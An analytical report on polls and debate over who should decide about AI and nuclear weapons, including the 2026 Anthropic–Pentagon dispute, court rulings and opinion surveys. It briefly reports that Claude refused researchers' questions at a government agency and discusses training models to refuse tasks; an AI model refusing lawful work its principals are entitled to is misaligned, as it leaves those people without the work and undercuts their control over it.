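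The wording may have favored safety proposals. Most people think of regulation as a way to prevent harm, so a regulation meant to strengthen innovation may have seemed odd. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to reduce this problem by describing both benefits and risks before each set of choices. The safety proposals also had no stated downside, such as a delayed medicine or a lost job.

### Why government barely beat the companies

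In the experiment, when one proposal put government in charge and the other put firms in charge, American respondents chose government only about 52.5% of the time. This small preference is surprising, given that nearly 70% of Georgia voters in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's poll chose government over self-regulation.

Part of the explanation is that a newspaper asks people directly to choose between government and companies, while in the experiment that choice was one line among three. Someone who mildly prefers government can easily choose on the basis of safety instead. Distrust of the government may also offset some of the distrust of companies.

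Carelessness also played a part. The survey included an attention check, a question with instructions to ignore its apparent subject and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Across the seven countries, 39% of respondents failed it, and in the United States 44% did. The check was hard because respondents had to read a long paragraph to the end. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, but the pattern was the same.

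The preference for government grew during the survey, which is more troubling. When a topic came second or third, people favoured government by 3 or 4 points more than when it came first. Since the overall gap is only 2.9 points, they must have had almost no preference in their first three choices. They may have needed practice with the format or formed an opinion as they went along. The preference for safety did not change in this way.

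An average can also mislead when some people care much more than others. Suppose 40 people out of 100 always choose firms. The other 60 prefer government, but that preference decides only a third of their choices, and they split the rest evenly. Government then wins two thirds of the choices made by the 60 and none of those made by the 40, or 40% overall, even though a majority prefers it. A marginal mean combines how many people want something with how much they care, so it doesn't show which option most people prefer.

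Some groups did have clearer views. Lundgren and Tallberg compared highly educated people who had high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for government was 8.6 points stronger, and its preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. Most officials who design AI rules come from the first group, so they may overestimate how much the public cares about who regulates and underestimate how much it cares about safety. People who knew more about AI also leaned more towards government. Left-right ideology made little difference, but the researchers measured it with questions about incomes, ownership and welfare, so the result is weak evidence about loyalty to a party or a president.

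Preferences look weaker in the ratings than in the choices. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that the most popular combination (safety, government, international) would score about 4.8 out of 7 and the least popular about 4.5, both above the midpoint of 4. Most people seem willing to put up with any of these arrangements.

Each country had at least 2,000 respondents, but the results are much less precise for some countries than for others. The British, Indian and South African samples included very few people with little education, so the survey company gave those respondents large weights. By the standard formula for the effect of weights, the 2,029 British respondents are about as informative as a simple random sample of 440, and the 2,060 Indian respondents as one of about 310. The American sample needed little weighting, which reduced its effective size by only about 5%. The lower precision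 is a reason for caution about small gaps, such as the British preference for international rules, but not about large ones, such as the British preference for safety.

### Regulating AI in warfare

Of the three topics, warfare is the closest to the nuclear question. Before these choices, people read that armies use AI to identify and attack targets, sometimes with little or no human oversight. They also read that some see this as an advantage in battle, while others worry about human responsibility, arms races and the laws of war. The gaps for all seven countries together were as follows:

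| Topic | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 (unclear) | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The main difference is in people's preference for international rules (last column), which was more than twice as strong for warfare as for the workplace and about three times as strong as for policing. This makes sense because a country's limits on its own weapons don't protect it from other countries' weapons.

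Even so, a 5-point preference is modest. When one proposal on warfare was national and the other international, respondents chose the international one about 54% of the time. The Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and the Americans again showed no significant preference.

For warfare, government won against technology firms about 53% of the time when the proposals differed, little better than it did overall. Many of the people who chose the firms were probably responding to the other features, or took "technology firms" to mean the people who understand the systems, rather than wanting companies to write the rules for weapons. The experiment also covered only who should develop regulation. Someone happy for engineers to write the standards for an automated missile defence may still want an elected leader, or a parliament, to decide whether to go to war.

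### Which part of a decision goes to experts

"Government authorities" could mean a president, a regulator or a parliament, and neither version of the regulator was a panel of independent experts. Eri Bertsou studied attitudes to experts directly in a conference paper, *When Do People Delegate Decisions to Experts?* She used a conjoint experiment in several European countries to examine whether citizens welcome experts, whether experts are more welcome on some issues, and what role citizens want them to have in making policy.

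In *Bring in the Experts?*, published in the European Journal of Political Research, Bertsou finds that how much people want independent experts involved in the decision-making process depends on the issue. This is a reason for caution about general questions on expert rule, such as Pew's, because a European who trusts experts with an economic problem may not trust them with nuclear weapons.

The role experts play matters just as much for AI. Experts could design the tests that a new model must pass, judge whether it has passed, or watch for problems after its release. Elected officials could also keep the job of judging whether a model has passed and leave the other two to experts. People who tell pollsters they trust independent experts to make decisions about AI could mean any or all of these jobs.

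### Voters who heard both sides on first use

Conjoint experiments collect quick reactions to short descriptions, whereas the online survey reported in *Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (Kull, Gallagher and colleagues, 2019) took 25 to 30 minutes. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 2,264 registered American voters from 7 January to 1 February 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. The polling firm Nielsen Scarborough drew the sample from a panel it had recruited by telephone and mail from randomly selected households.

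The researchers first told voters what nuclear weapons do and how many each country had. Nearly half of the voters (47%) said the American arsenal was bigger than they had expected, and 12% said it was smaller, so many would otherwise have answered with a wrong idea of its size. The voters then read arguments for and against several policies. Experts who supported the Trump administration's nuclear policy and experts who wanted more restraint both reviewed the text. The researchers did not say which politicians or officials had made each argument, because that might have told people what their party thought.

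Half of the sample, 1,133 voters, then considered a bill to limit the president's sole authority. Under the bill, the president could still order a nuclear response if a nuclear strike were launched against the United States or an ally. To use nuclear weapons first, he would have to consult Congress, and Congress would have to declare war on the target country. The margin of error for these questions is 2.9 points.

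The wording appears in the questionnaire, *Survey on Nuclear Weapons Policy*. The argument for the bill was that starting a nuclear war is the most important decision a president can make, and that nobody should make it alone, especially under tremendous stress. The argument included an exception for a nuclear attack on the country, when a decision might have to be made very fast. Another reason given for the bill was that the Founders gave Congress the decision to go to war.

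The argument against was that the president, as commander in chief, may use force to defend the country. Congress last declared war during World War II, so its approval would be extremely hard to get. Enemies might then stop believing that the United States would answer a major non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, which "could weaken deterrence and be very dangerous."

| Response | All voters | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
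|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the argument for the bill convincing | 78% | 63% | 91% | 79% |
| Found it very convincing | 47% | 26% | 67% | 41% |
| Found the argument against convincing | 53% | 75% | 34% | 49% |
| Found it very convincing | 19% | 33% | 9% | 12% |
| Congress should pass the bill | 68% | 59% | 74% | 73% |
| Congress should not | 30% | 40% | 23% | 24% |

More Republicans found the argument against the bill convincing than the argument for it, yet most Republicans supported the bill. At least a third of Republicans must have both accepted the point about deterrence and wanted Congress to have a vote. Among voters who approved of Trump, 58% supported the bill. The parties were 41 points apart on the argument against and 28 points apart on the argument for, but only 15 points apart on whether to support the bill.

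An ordinary YouGov poll in late 2025 suggested that 76% of Americans rejected sole authority over first use. The Maryland figure was 68%, but for a stricter bill that required a declaration of war and not just approval. The two polls were also six years apart and had different questions, so the 8-point gap means little. Most of the Maryland respondents supported the bill even though they had just read about deterrence, which suggests that most opposition to sole authority isn't simply due to people never having heard of deterrence.

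A wish to ban first use can't be the whole reason voters in the survey wanted Congress involved. Shortly before they considered the bill, the same voters chose between three policies on first use. Only 22% wanted the United States to declare that it would never use nuclear weapons first, while 18% wanted it to name the attacks that might make it do so and 57% wanted it to remain ambiguous. So at least 46% of voters supported the bill without wanting a promise of no first use, though some of them may have wanted to keep the threat as a bluff.

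At least a quarter of voters wanted both the ambiguity and the bill. But the bill would reduce the ambiguity, because an enemy could read the law and would know that a first strike needed a public vote. Nearly the same point appeared in the argument against the bill, and these voters either rejected it or thought the loss of ambiguity was acceptable.

Voters can also give inconsistent answers after a briefing. In another part of the survey, 65% supported putting smaller nuclear warheads on submarine missiles so that the United States could respond quickly to a Russian attack of the same type. On the next question, about the general principle, only 43% thought the country needed the ability to match an enemy's type of weapon, while 49% thought the ability to retaliate with a major strike was enough. At least 14% therefore supported the new weapon while rejecting the main reason for it.

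### What a briefing can and can't show

The main weakness of the Maryland survey is that it measured opinion on the bill only once, after the briefing. If support was already 68% before the briefing, the briefing had no net effect. The other half of the sample answered questions about arms control treaties instead. If the survey had asked some of them about the bill without showing them the arguments, comparing the two groups would have shown the arguments' effect.

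Organisers of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, question a random sample, then bring some or all of the people together to discuss the subject and put questions to specialists. Afterwards they ask the original questions again to see who changed their mind. The discussion is closer to what happens in a legislature than reading alone at a screen is. But the method costs much more, and people who will give up a weekend for it may differ from those who won't.

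The people who write a briefing can influence the result. In the Maryland text, the argument against the bill was about deterrence and the Constitution. It did not describe a crisis in which a first strike might have to come within hours, which some voters might have found more persuasive. The argument for the bill conceded from the start that the president could retaliate without Congress, so nobody had to decide whether Congress should vote while missiles were in flight.

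The choice of comparison matters even more for an unfamiliar technology. The Maryland programme's 2024 survey on AI regulation used a comparison with drug testing, which is helpful but brings to mind a regulator with legal powers and scientific staff. A briefing that compared AI to nuclear weapons might make people think of a president, while a comparison with software might make them question why anyone needs permission.

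### A direct test of the three deciders

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary whether a president, an expert panel or a standing institution would decide, but their method could do it. The simplest version would show people those three names. The trouble is that "the president" makes people think of whoever holds the office, and a commission differs from a panel in several ways at once. It would be more informative to vary the things that distinguish them:

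| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| How many people decide | One | Nine |
| Who they are | Elected politicians | Technical specialists |
| How they decide | As they think best | Under published rules, with written reasons |
| Who can overrule them | Nobody | Congress |

One elected politician who decides as he thinks best and can't be overruled has the equivalent of sole authority. Nine specialists with the same freedom are Dahl's guardians. If they must follow published rules and Congress can overrule them, they look much more like a regulatory commission. All 16 combinations are possible. For example, one specialist working under rules resembles the single administrator the Kemeny inquiry proposed.

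Each pair would also need a situation that is the same for both proposals, so that respondents compare two ways of handling one decision. The researchers could describe an AI model that criminals are using to attack hospitals and ask who should be able to order its withdrawal. The deadline for the decision would be ten minutes in some pairs and two days or six months in others. Changing only the deadline would test the argument from speed. The researchers could do the same for a nuclear strike in a second set of pairs.

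The American part of Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is a guide to the sample size this would need. With 2,012 people and nine pairs each, the margin of error on the gap between government and firms was about 1.5 points. If the pairs were split evenly among three deadlines, the margin would be about 2.6 points for each deadline and about 3.7 for a change between two of them. A sample of that size could reliably detect a shift of 6 points or more. Comparing Republicans with Democrats would take several thousand people.

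The results could settle some of the disagreements about what the polls mean. If people favoured one decider when a decision was due in ten minutes and nine when it was due in six months, their support for a single leader would reflect a wish for speed rather than for one person in charge. If they liked specialists only when Congress could overrule them, "independent experts" in the AI polls would mean advisers, or a regulator that Congress could overrule. If the published rules mattered more than who the deciders were, support for an institution would be stronger than polls about "the federal government" suggest.

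A random half of the respondents could read arguments for each kind of decider before answering. Comparing the two halves' answers would show how much the arguments matter, which the Maryland survey could not. Some respondents in the other half could see "the president" instead of "one elected politician", with everything else unchanged, to measure how much the incumbent affects opinion of the office.

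## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Polls on who should make decisions about AI usually include the companies that make it as an option, and few Americans choose them. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic claimed a veto over two military uses of its Claude models, and the US government responded by trying to exclude it from defence work. Commentators then argued about what the country would have done if a private company had owned the atomic bomb.

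### Two conditions and a deadline

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025. That September it demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's account in a court petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then dropped all but two of its restrictions. It still refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved.

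Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained these conditions in a statement that the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Amodei opposed mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's whole life. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on technical grounds, arguing that current models were too unreliable to choose targets, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Engineers can test a claim about reliability, but how much surveillance a democracy should accept is a moral question, and Robert Dahl would have given the head of an AI company no special authority on it.

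On Tuesday 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5:01 pm on Friday to allow unrestricted use. According to *Anthropic has solved alignment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, or to label the company a "supply chain risk". Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

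On 27 February Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation, which the government had previously used only against foreign firms, and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have defence contracts, so the ban could have destroyed Anthropic. Thompson thought the ban went beyond the law, which covers only work under government contracts. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for classified use.

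### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. One covers an "adversary" who might compromise a national security system, while the other covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate one. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in separate courts and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under the narrower law in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She described the record of the government's written justification for its actions as "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

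The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the broader law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

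The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved unclear wording in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. It did not matter to them whether Anthropic meant harm, but Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

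*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic later resolved the cases in which Claude had refused. Hegseth also skipped procedures that the law required before a designation. The judges called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for such procedures, which is that a decision-maker who has to hear the other side may learn that he is wrong.

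The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its own contracts but cannot enforce the wider ban. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the ruling could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

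On 18 November, the government asked the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The rehearing request was still pending in early December.

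Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the department's suppliers develop weapons, so it has no use for one that forbids weapons development. He also said Claude was no longer used for "war activities", although CNBC reported that the military had relied on it during the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

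### What if a company had built the bomb?

In January 2026 Amodei had criticised the sale of advanced AI chips to China, saying it was a bit like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison seriously. Nuclear weapons limit what other countries can do to their owner, which is why the United States could bomb Iran but would hesitate to bomb North Korea. If AI is becoming that powerful, he argued, a company that controls the best models is building a power base that could one day rival the US military, and no government would tolerate that, whatever it thought of the company's motives. Thompson concluded that Anthropic had to leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

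He accepted that current models are not this powerful, so his argument is about where AI is heading. He also shared some of Amodei's worry about surveillance. He thought much of people's privacy had depended on how much work it took to spy on them, and AI removes most of that work. But he wanted new laws and stronger oversight instead, because he thought letting an "unelected executive" decide how the government may use a powerful technology was a step towards despotism.

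Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, reaches much the same conclusion. It argues that a state must be stronger than any private group within its borders to enforce its laws, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. Smith disliked Hegseth's behavior and counted Amodei as a friend, but he thought no state would let a company keep full control of a weapon more powerful than a nuclear bomb.

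*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes an imaginary 1945 in which Truman is about to invade Japan when a private company tells him it has the atomic bomb. The company offers to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. It will sell him a bomb only if the weapon disarms itself near a city, but it keeps unrestricted bombs of its own. Torenberg expects readers to find this intolerable, and most probably will. But most of the atomic scientists in Chicago also wanted a demonstration, and readers who think they were right may be less sure that the company is wrong to set its terms. The company's possession of working bombs is plainly intolerable, and that is a reason to regulate what it owns and builds, whatever terms it offers the army.

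Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, based his argument on democracy instead of power. In a post that Thompson quotes, he asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Even a simple limit has to be interpreted. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. Luckey thought elected leaders should make such decisions. He has an interest in the outcome, since his company sells to the Pentagon and competes with suppliers that attach conditions, but the problem he describes is real. Anthropic's term "mass surveillance" would also need interpreting.

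Supporters of the Pentagon also made a narrower argument that doesn't depend on the bomb. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on for its missions, because commanders can't be sure the product will work when they need it. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the government should stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

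### Process, outcome and trust

Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, has called for more government oversight of AI for years. Critics called people like him hypocrites for opposing government control when it arrived. In the fullest reply to this charge, Wiblin (2026) argued that people can care about both who decides and what they decide. He gave the example of someone who thinks cities should control planning but lives in a city whose mayor blocks all new housing. The process he believes in conflicts with the result he wants, and he may reasonably give weight to both.

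This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but if people may abandon a process whenever it produces a bad enough result, supporters of the Pentagon may do so too, and the process no longer settles anything. Wiblin needs the distinction less than he suggests, because much of what he objected to was itself bad process. Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished a company for its speech. A person who cares only about process can object to that without having any opinion about surveillance.

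Wiblin also thought Thompson had confused predicting something with approving of it. Powerful governments may well crush companies that defy them, but that doesn't make it acceptable. Thompson invites this criticism when he writes that might "still makes right", though his call for new laws suggests he doesn't simply want the stronger side to win.

Wiblin's best point is that a government that really believed companies were building something like nuclear weapons would make rules for the whole industry, guard against theft of the designs, ask Congress for legislation and try to keep AI researchers on its side. In March 2026 the government was doing none of this. It had punished Anthropic over a contract, and by Wiblin's account it then accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. So the nuclear comparison might justify strong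 government control of AI without justifying what this government did.

He also disputed how much power Anthropic had claimed. Under its contract, the company could not suddenly cut the military off from Claude, even if it strongly objected to an operation. A sensible defence secretary might welcome limits like Anthropic's as a check on a less scrupulous successor. Proposals to involve a second person in a nuclear launch order rest on the same idea, though in Anthropic's case the second person would work for a supplier.

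Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, sided with neither party. They argued that Anthropic was free to refuse a sale and was also improving its commercially valuable reputation as the ethical AI company. The Pentagon buys things that kill people, and they thought it could reasonably look for a supplier that didn't object to that. They objected only to its threats. They argued that if Americans don't want the military to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, they should get Congress to forbid it, and should also strengthen the laws that protect companies from government pressure over contracts.

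Sanders and Schneier therefore agree with Thompson about the remedy, though they blame the government far more than he does. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Smith quotes at length, took a similar view of the contract. He doubted that the military should ever have accepted Anthropic's terms, but thought it should have done no more than cancel the contract. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, read Thompson's article as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism. Gruber (2026) added that Congress was absent from the dispute. It had written the two laws that Hegseth used, but no law specified whether the military could use AI in the ways Anthropic refused to allow.

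### How closely AI resembles the bomb

The government built the first atomic bombs, while private companies built the leading AI models. Torenberg considers this difference circumstantial because he thinks any president would have taken charge of the bomb, whoever had made it. He may be right, but how the government takes charge still matters. Congress debated atomic energy for months before passing the 1946 law, which applied to everyone, whereas Hegseth designated a single company within days of an ultimatum. The nuclear precedent supports Thompson's proposal for new laws much better than it supports the designation.

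Civilian uses weaken the comparison further. Businesses use Claude to write software, and it reportedly also appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the seizure of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Warheads have no civilian use. Smith admits that governments let people own cars, which can kill a crowd, because the economy depends on them. Controlling AI as strictly as warheads would mean controlling its civilian uses too. Reactors are a closer parallel, because private companies have owned them under federal licence since the 1950s. A licence sets safety requirements but doesn't oblige the owner to help with every lawful military project.

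Anthropic's condition about surveillance has no nuclear counterpart. Even if a state needs to be stronger than any private army, it doesn't necessarily need to be able to watch all its citizens. The danger of surveillance here comes from the government itself, so the argument that only the government can be trusted with dangerous technology doesn't apply.

A company's veto is weak because AI is easy to copy. The president in Torenberg's story has no one else to turn to, but the real Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours and was already using dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sanders and Schneier report that users prefer the best model to the tenth best only about six times out of ten. If three suppliers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing some use, the military would still find a willing one 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, of the time. According to notes on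 his essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks brave acts by one company are not enough and wants a shared norm like the one against using nuclear weapons in war.

But models are not always interchangeable. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael said in May that Anthropic's Mythos model had particular abilities in finding security flaws, and called it "a separate national security moment". User preferences in everyday tasks are weak evidence about that sort of work. If one company gets far ahead in a capability that matters in war, its veto becomes strong, which strengthens Thompson's argument. Copying also limits what the government can achieve by taking control of one firm. In the week of the ultimatum, according to *Anthropic has solved alignment*, Anthropic published evidence that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent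 accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

Nobody can easily check whether the military is keeping to a limit on AI. Nuclear inspectors can count material and install cameras, but a company whose model runs inside a classified network has no comparable way to check. A Semafor report that Thompson quotes shows how little information Anthropic had about the military's use of Claude. An Anthropic official discussed the Maduro raid with an executive at Palantir, the contractor that provides the military with access to Claude. The executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected.

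A developer can get round this problem by training the model to refuse forbidden tasks, so that the limit works without an inspector. But this kind of training worried the appeals judges. Although the government no longer claimed by the end of the case that Anthropic could manipulate its military version of Claude once it was installed, the majority thought the company's control over training was enough of a risk. Voters have a similar problem with the Pentagon's promise to use AI lawfully, because they can't see classified operations and so can't tell whether the promise is kept or what the lawyers think it allows.

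This makes it harder to say who was accountable. Thompson and Luckey contrast elected leaders with an unelected executive, but Hegseth was not elected either. He answers to the president, and the Constitution bars Trump from another term. An election every four years is a poor way to make an official explain or reverse a single decision about a contractor. When an official goes beyond the law, the courts are the main check. One court overruled Hegseth six months later. The other court allowed him to act without the required procedures and thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility.

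Amodei was hardly more accountable. Voters can't remove him, and he had no duty to explain his conditions, although he did so in public. The government could overrule him in practice by buying from someone else. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he also has to satisfy public investors, some of whom may care more about military revenue than about surveillance. A law passed by Congress after a public debate would provide far more accountability than either man's position does.

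### What pollsters asked

Polls during the dispute mostly favoured Anthropic, which is surprising given how few Americans trust AI companies to govern AI. All the surveys in the table took place online or come from online pollsters, and cover only the United States.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in shortened form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF and Morning Consult | 25 February 2026, 1,976 adults | Do technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products, even if the government disagrees? | Yes 67% |
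| ITIF and Morning Consult | Same survey | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict uses, or have to give the military full access? | Restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Change Research | 8–12 March 2026, 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if an AI company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military decides 17% |
| Change Research | Same survey | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth and the department? | Anthropic 47%, Hegseth 31%, not sure 21% |
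| Americans for Responsible Innovation and Morning Consult | 6–8 March 2026, 2,200 adults | Should decisions to use lethal force involve human judgement? | Agree 75% |

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, commissioned the first survey two days before the designation. ITIF's memo *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) paraphrases most of the survey's questions. In the memo's wording, 53% said AI companies "should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used", including by banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The alternative was that they "should be required to provide the military with full access to ensure national security". The majority view suits ITIF, which generally argues against heavy regulation of technology companies.

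At least 14% of respondents said companies have a responsibility to set limits but did not choose to let them restrict uses when the question mentioned military access and national security. Support for letting companies restrict uses was higher among Democrats (58%) than Republicans (43%). The question left out most of what people argued about, including options for Congress to set the limits or for the Pentagon to cancel the contract and take no further action against the company.

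Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about the case, and 56% had heard not much or nothing at all. Among those aware of it, 50% thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach and 35% thought it was necessary for national security.

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) names no outside sponsor. The firm works mostly for Democratic campaigns and progressive groups, which had little reason to wish Hegseth well. Its first question had three main answers:

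- The company "should have the right to decide how its technology is used", even against the military's wishes.
- The company and the military should work out a compromise together.
- The military should be able to use any important American technology, "whether the company agrees or not".

The company was by far the most common answer, at 42%, but about as many voters (40%) chose one of the two answers that gave the military at least some say. The remaining 18% answered differently. Some of those who chose "something else" wanted Congress to write rules on how the government may use AI, the remedy that Thompson, Sanders and Schneier all recommend. The poll would have been more useful if it had listed that option.

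When Change Research described the dispute and named the people in it, respondents answered largely along party lines. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Two weeks earlier, 43% of Republicans had told Morning Consult that companies should be allowed to restrict military uses. The different wording must explain some of this gap, but Trump had also attacked Anthropic between the two polls. Polls about the president's nuclear powers show the same partisan effect.

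Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned the third survey. Its president, Brad Carson, had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. Rocco (2026) reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment rather than being left entirely to AI systems". Many Hegseth supporters could agree with that. The survey also found that 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance. The headline treats this concern as support for limits, though a person can worry about something without wanting to ban it. The announcement includes no question about who should set the limits.

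### The company or its limits

Respondents who sided with Anthropic may have wanted the company to decide, or may only have agreed with its decision. The ITIF survey provides the best evidence on this because respondents also said whom they trusted most on AI decisions. Only 14% named AI companies, the same share that named the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board and 25% weren't sure. So at least 39% of Americans would let AI companies restrict the military's use of their products but did not name those companies as the most trusted.

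The limits themselves were popular. In the same survey, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and only 21% favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. More people thought AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous (54%) than necessary for safety (30%). The question about restricting uses gave surveillance and autonomous weapons as its examples, so anyone who disliked either had a reason to side with the company.

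Change Research's question avoided this problem by mentioning only "certain purposes", and 42% still backed the company's right to decide, which suggests some support for the company itself. That support may come less from views about governing AI than from the ordinary business idea that a seller can turn down a customer. Some Trump voters also reasoned from ideas about business but reached the opposite conclusion. They told Change Research that a company that takes the government's money can't then dictate how the government uses the product.

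A later poll makes it even less likely that Americans want AI companies in charge. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, respondents preferred the government to the companies by 49% to 16% in disputes over safety. In March, respondents had preferred Anthropic to the military by 42% to 17%. The questions and samples differ, but people may support whichever side they expect to be more cautious, which would fit both results if they usually expect that of the government on safety rules and expected it of Anthropic on autonomous weapons.

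Wiblin cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported companies that restrict military use of AI as said the military should use it however it wants. He asks whether it is democratic to deny people what they want. The poll is evidence against the claim that Anthropic was defying the public. But if people supported the limits rather than the company, the democratic answer would be to put the limits into law, so that a new chief executive could not remove them.

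Pollsters could test this by varying the limit the company sets. They could ask half of a sample about a company that refuses to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance, and the other half about one that refuses to help shoot down missiles aimed at an ally's cities. Similar support in both groups would mean that people were defending the company's right to choose, while a collapse in the second group would mean that they were defending the limit on surveillance. Pollsters could also ask whether the company, Congress or an independent board should set each limit, which would directly compare the company with the deciders that Americans say they trust more.

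## Who decides about advanced AI in late 2026

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use a model it already had. Whether to release a powerful model is a bigger decision, because it affects everyone who might use the model or be harmed by its use. No federal law assigns that decision to anyone, and in practice the company that built the model makes it. The president's officials sometimes intervene, using powers Congress gave them for other purposes. Many members of the Congress that meets in January want a regulator to make the final decision.

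### The president and his officials

In September 2026 Donald Trump rejected calls for AI rules and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. This is an argument for control by a single leader, but Trump has mostly declined to take the power it assumes. His executive order of 2 June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

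Under the order, a developer can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials presented the details to leading companies in August but did not plan to publish them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be secret. The review appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington. A company that disagrees with the reviewers can still release its model.

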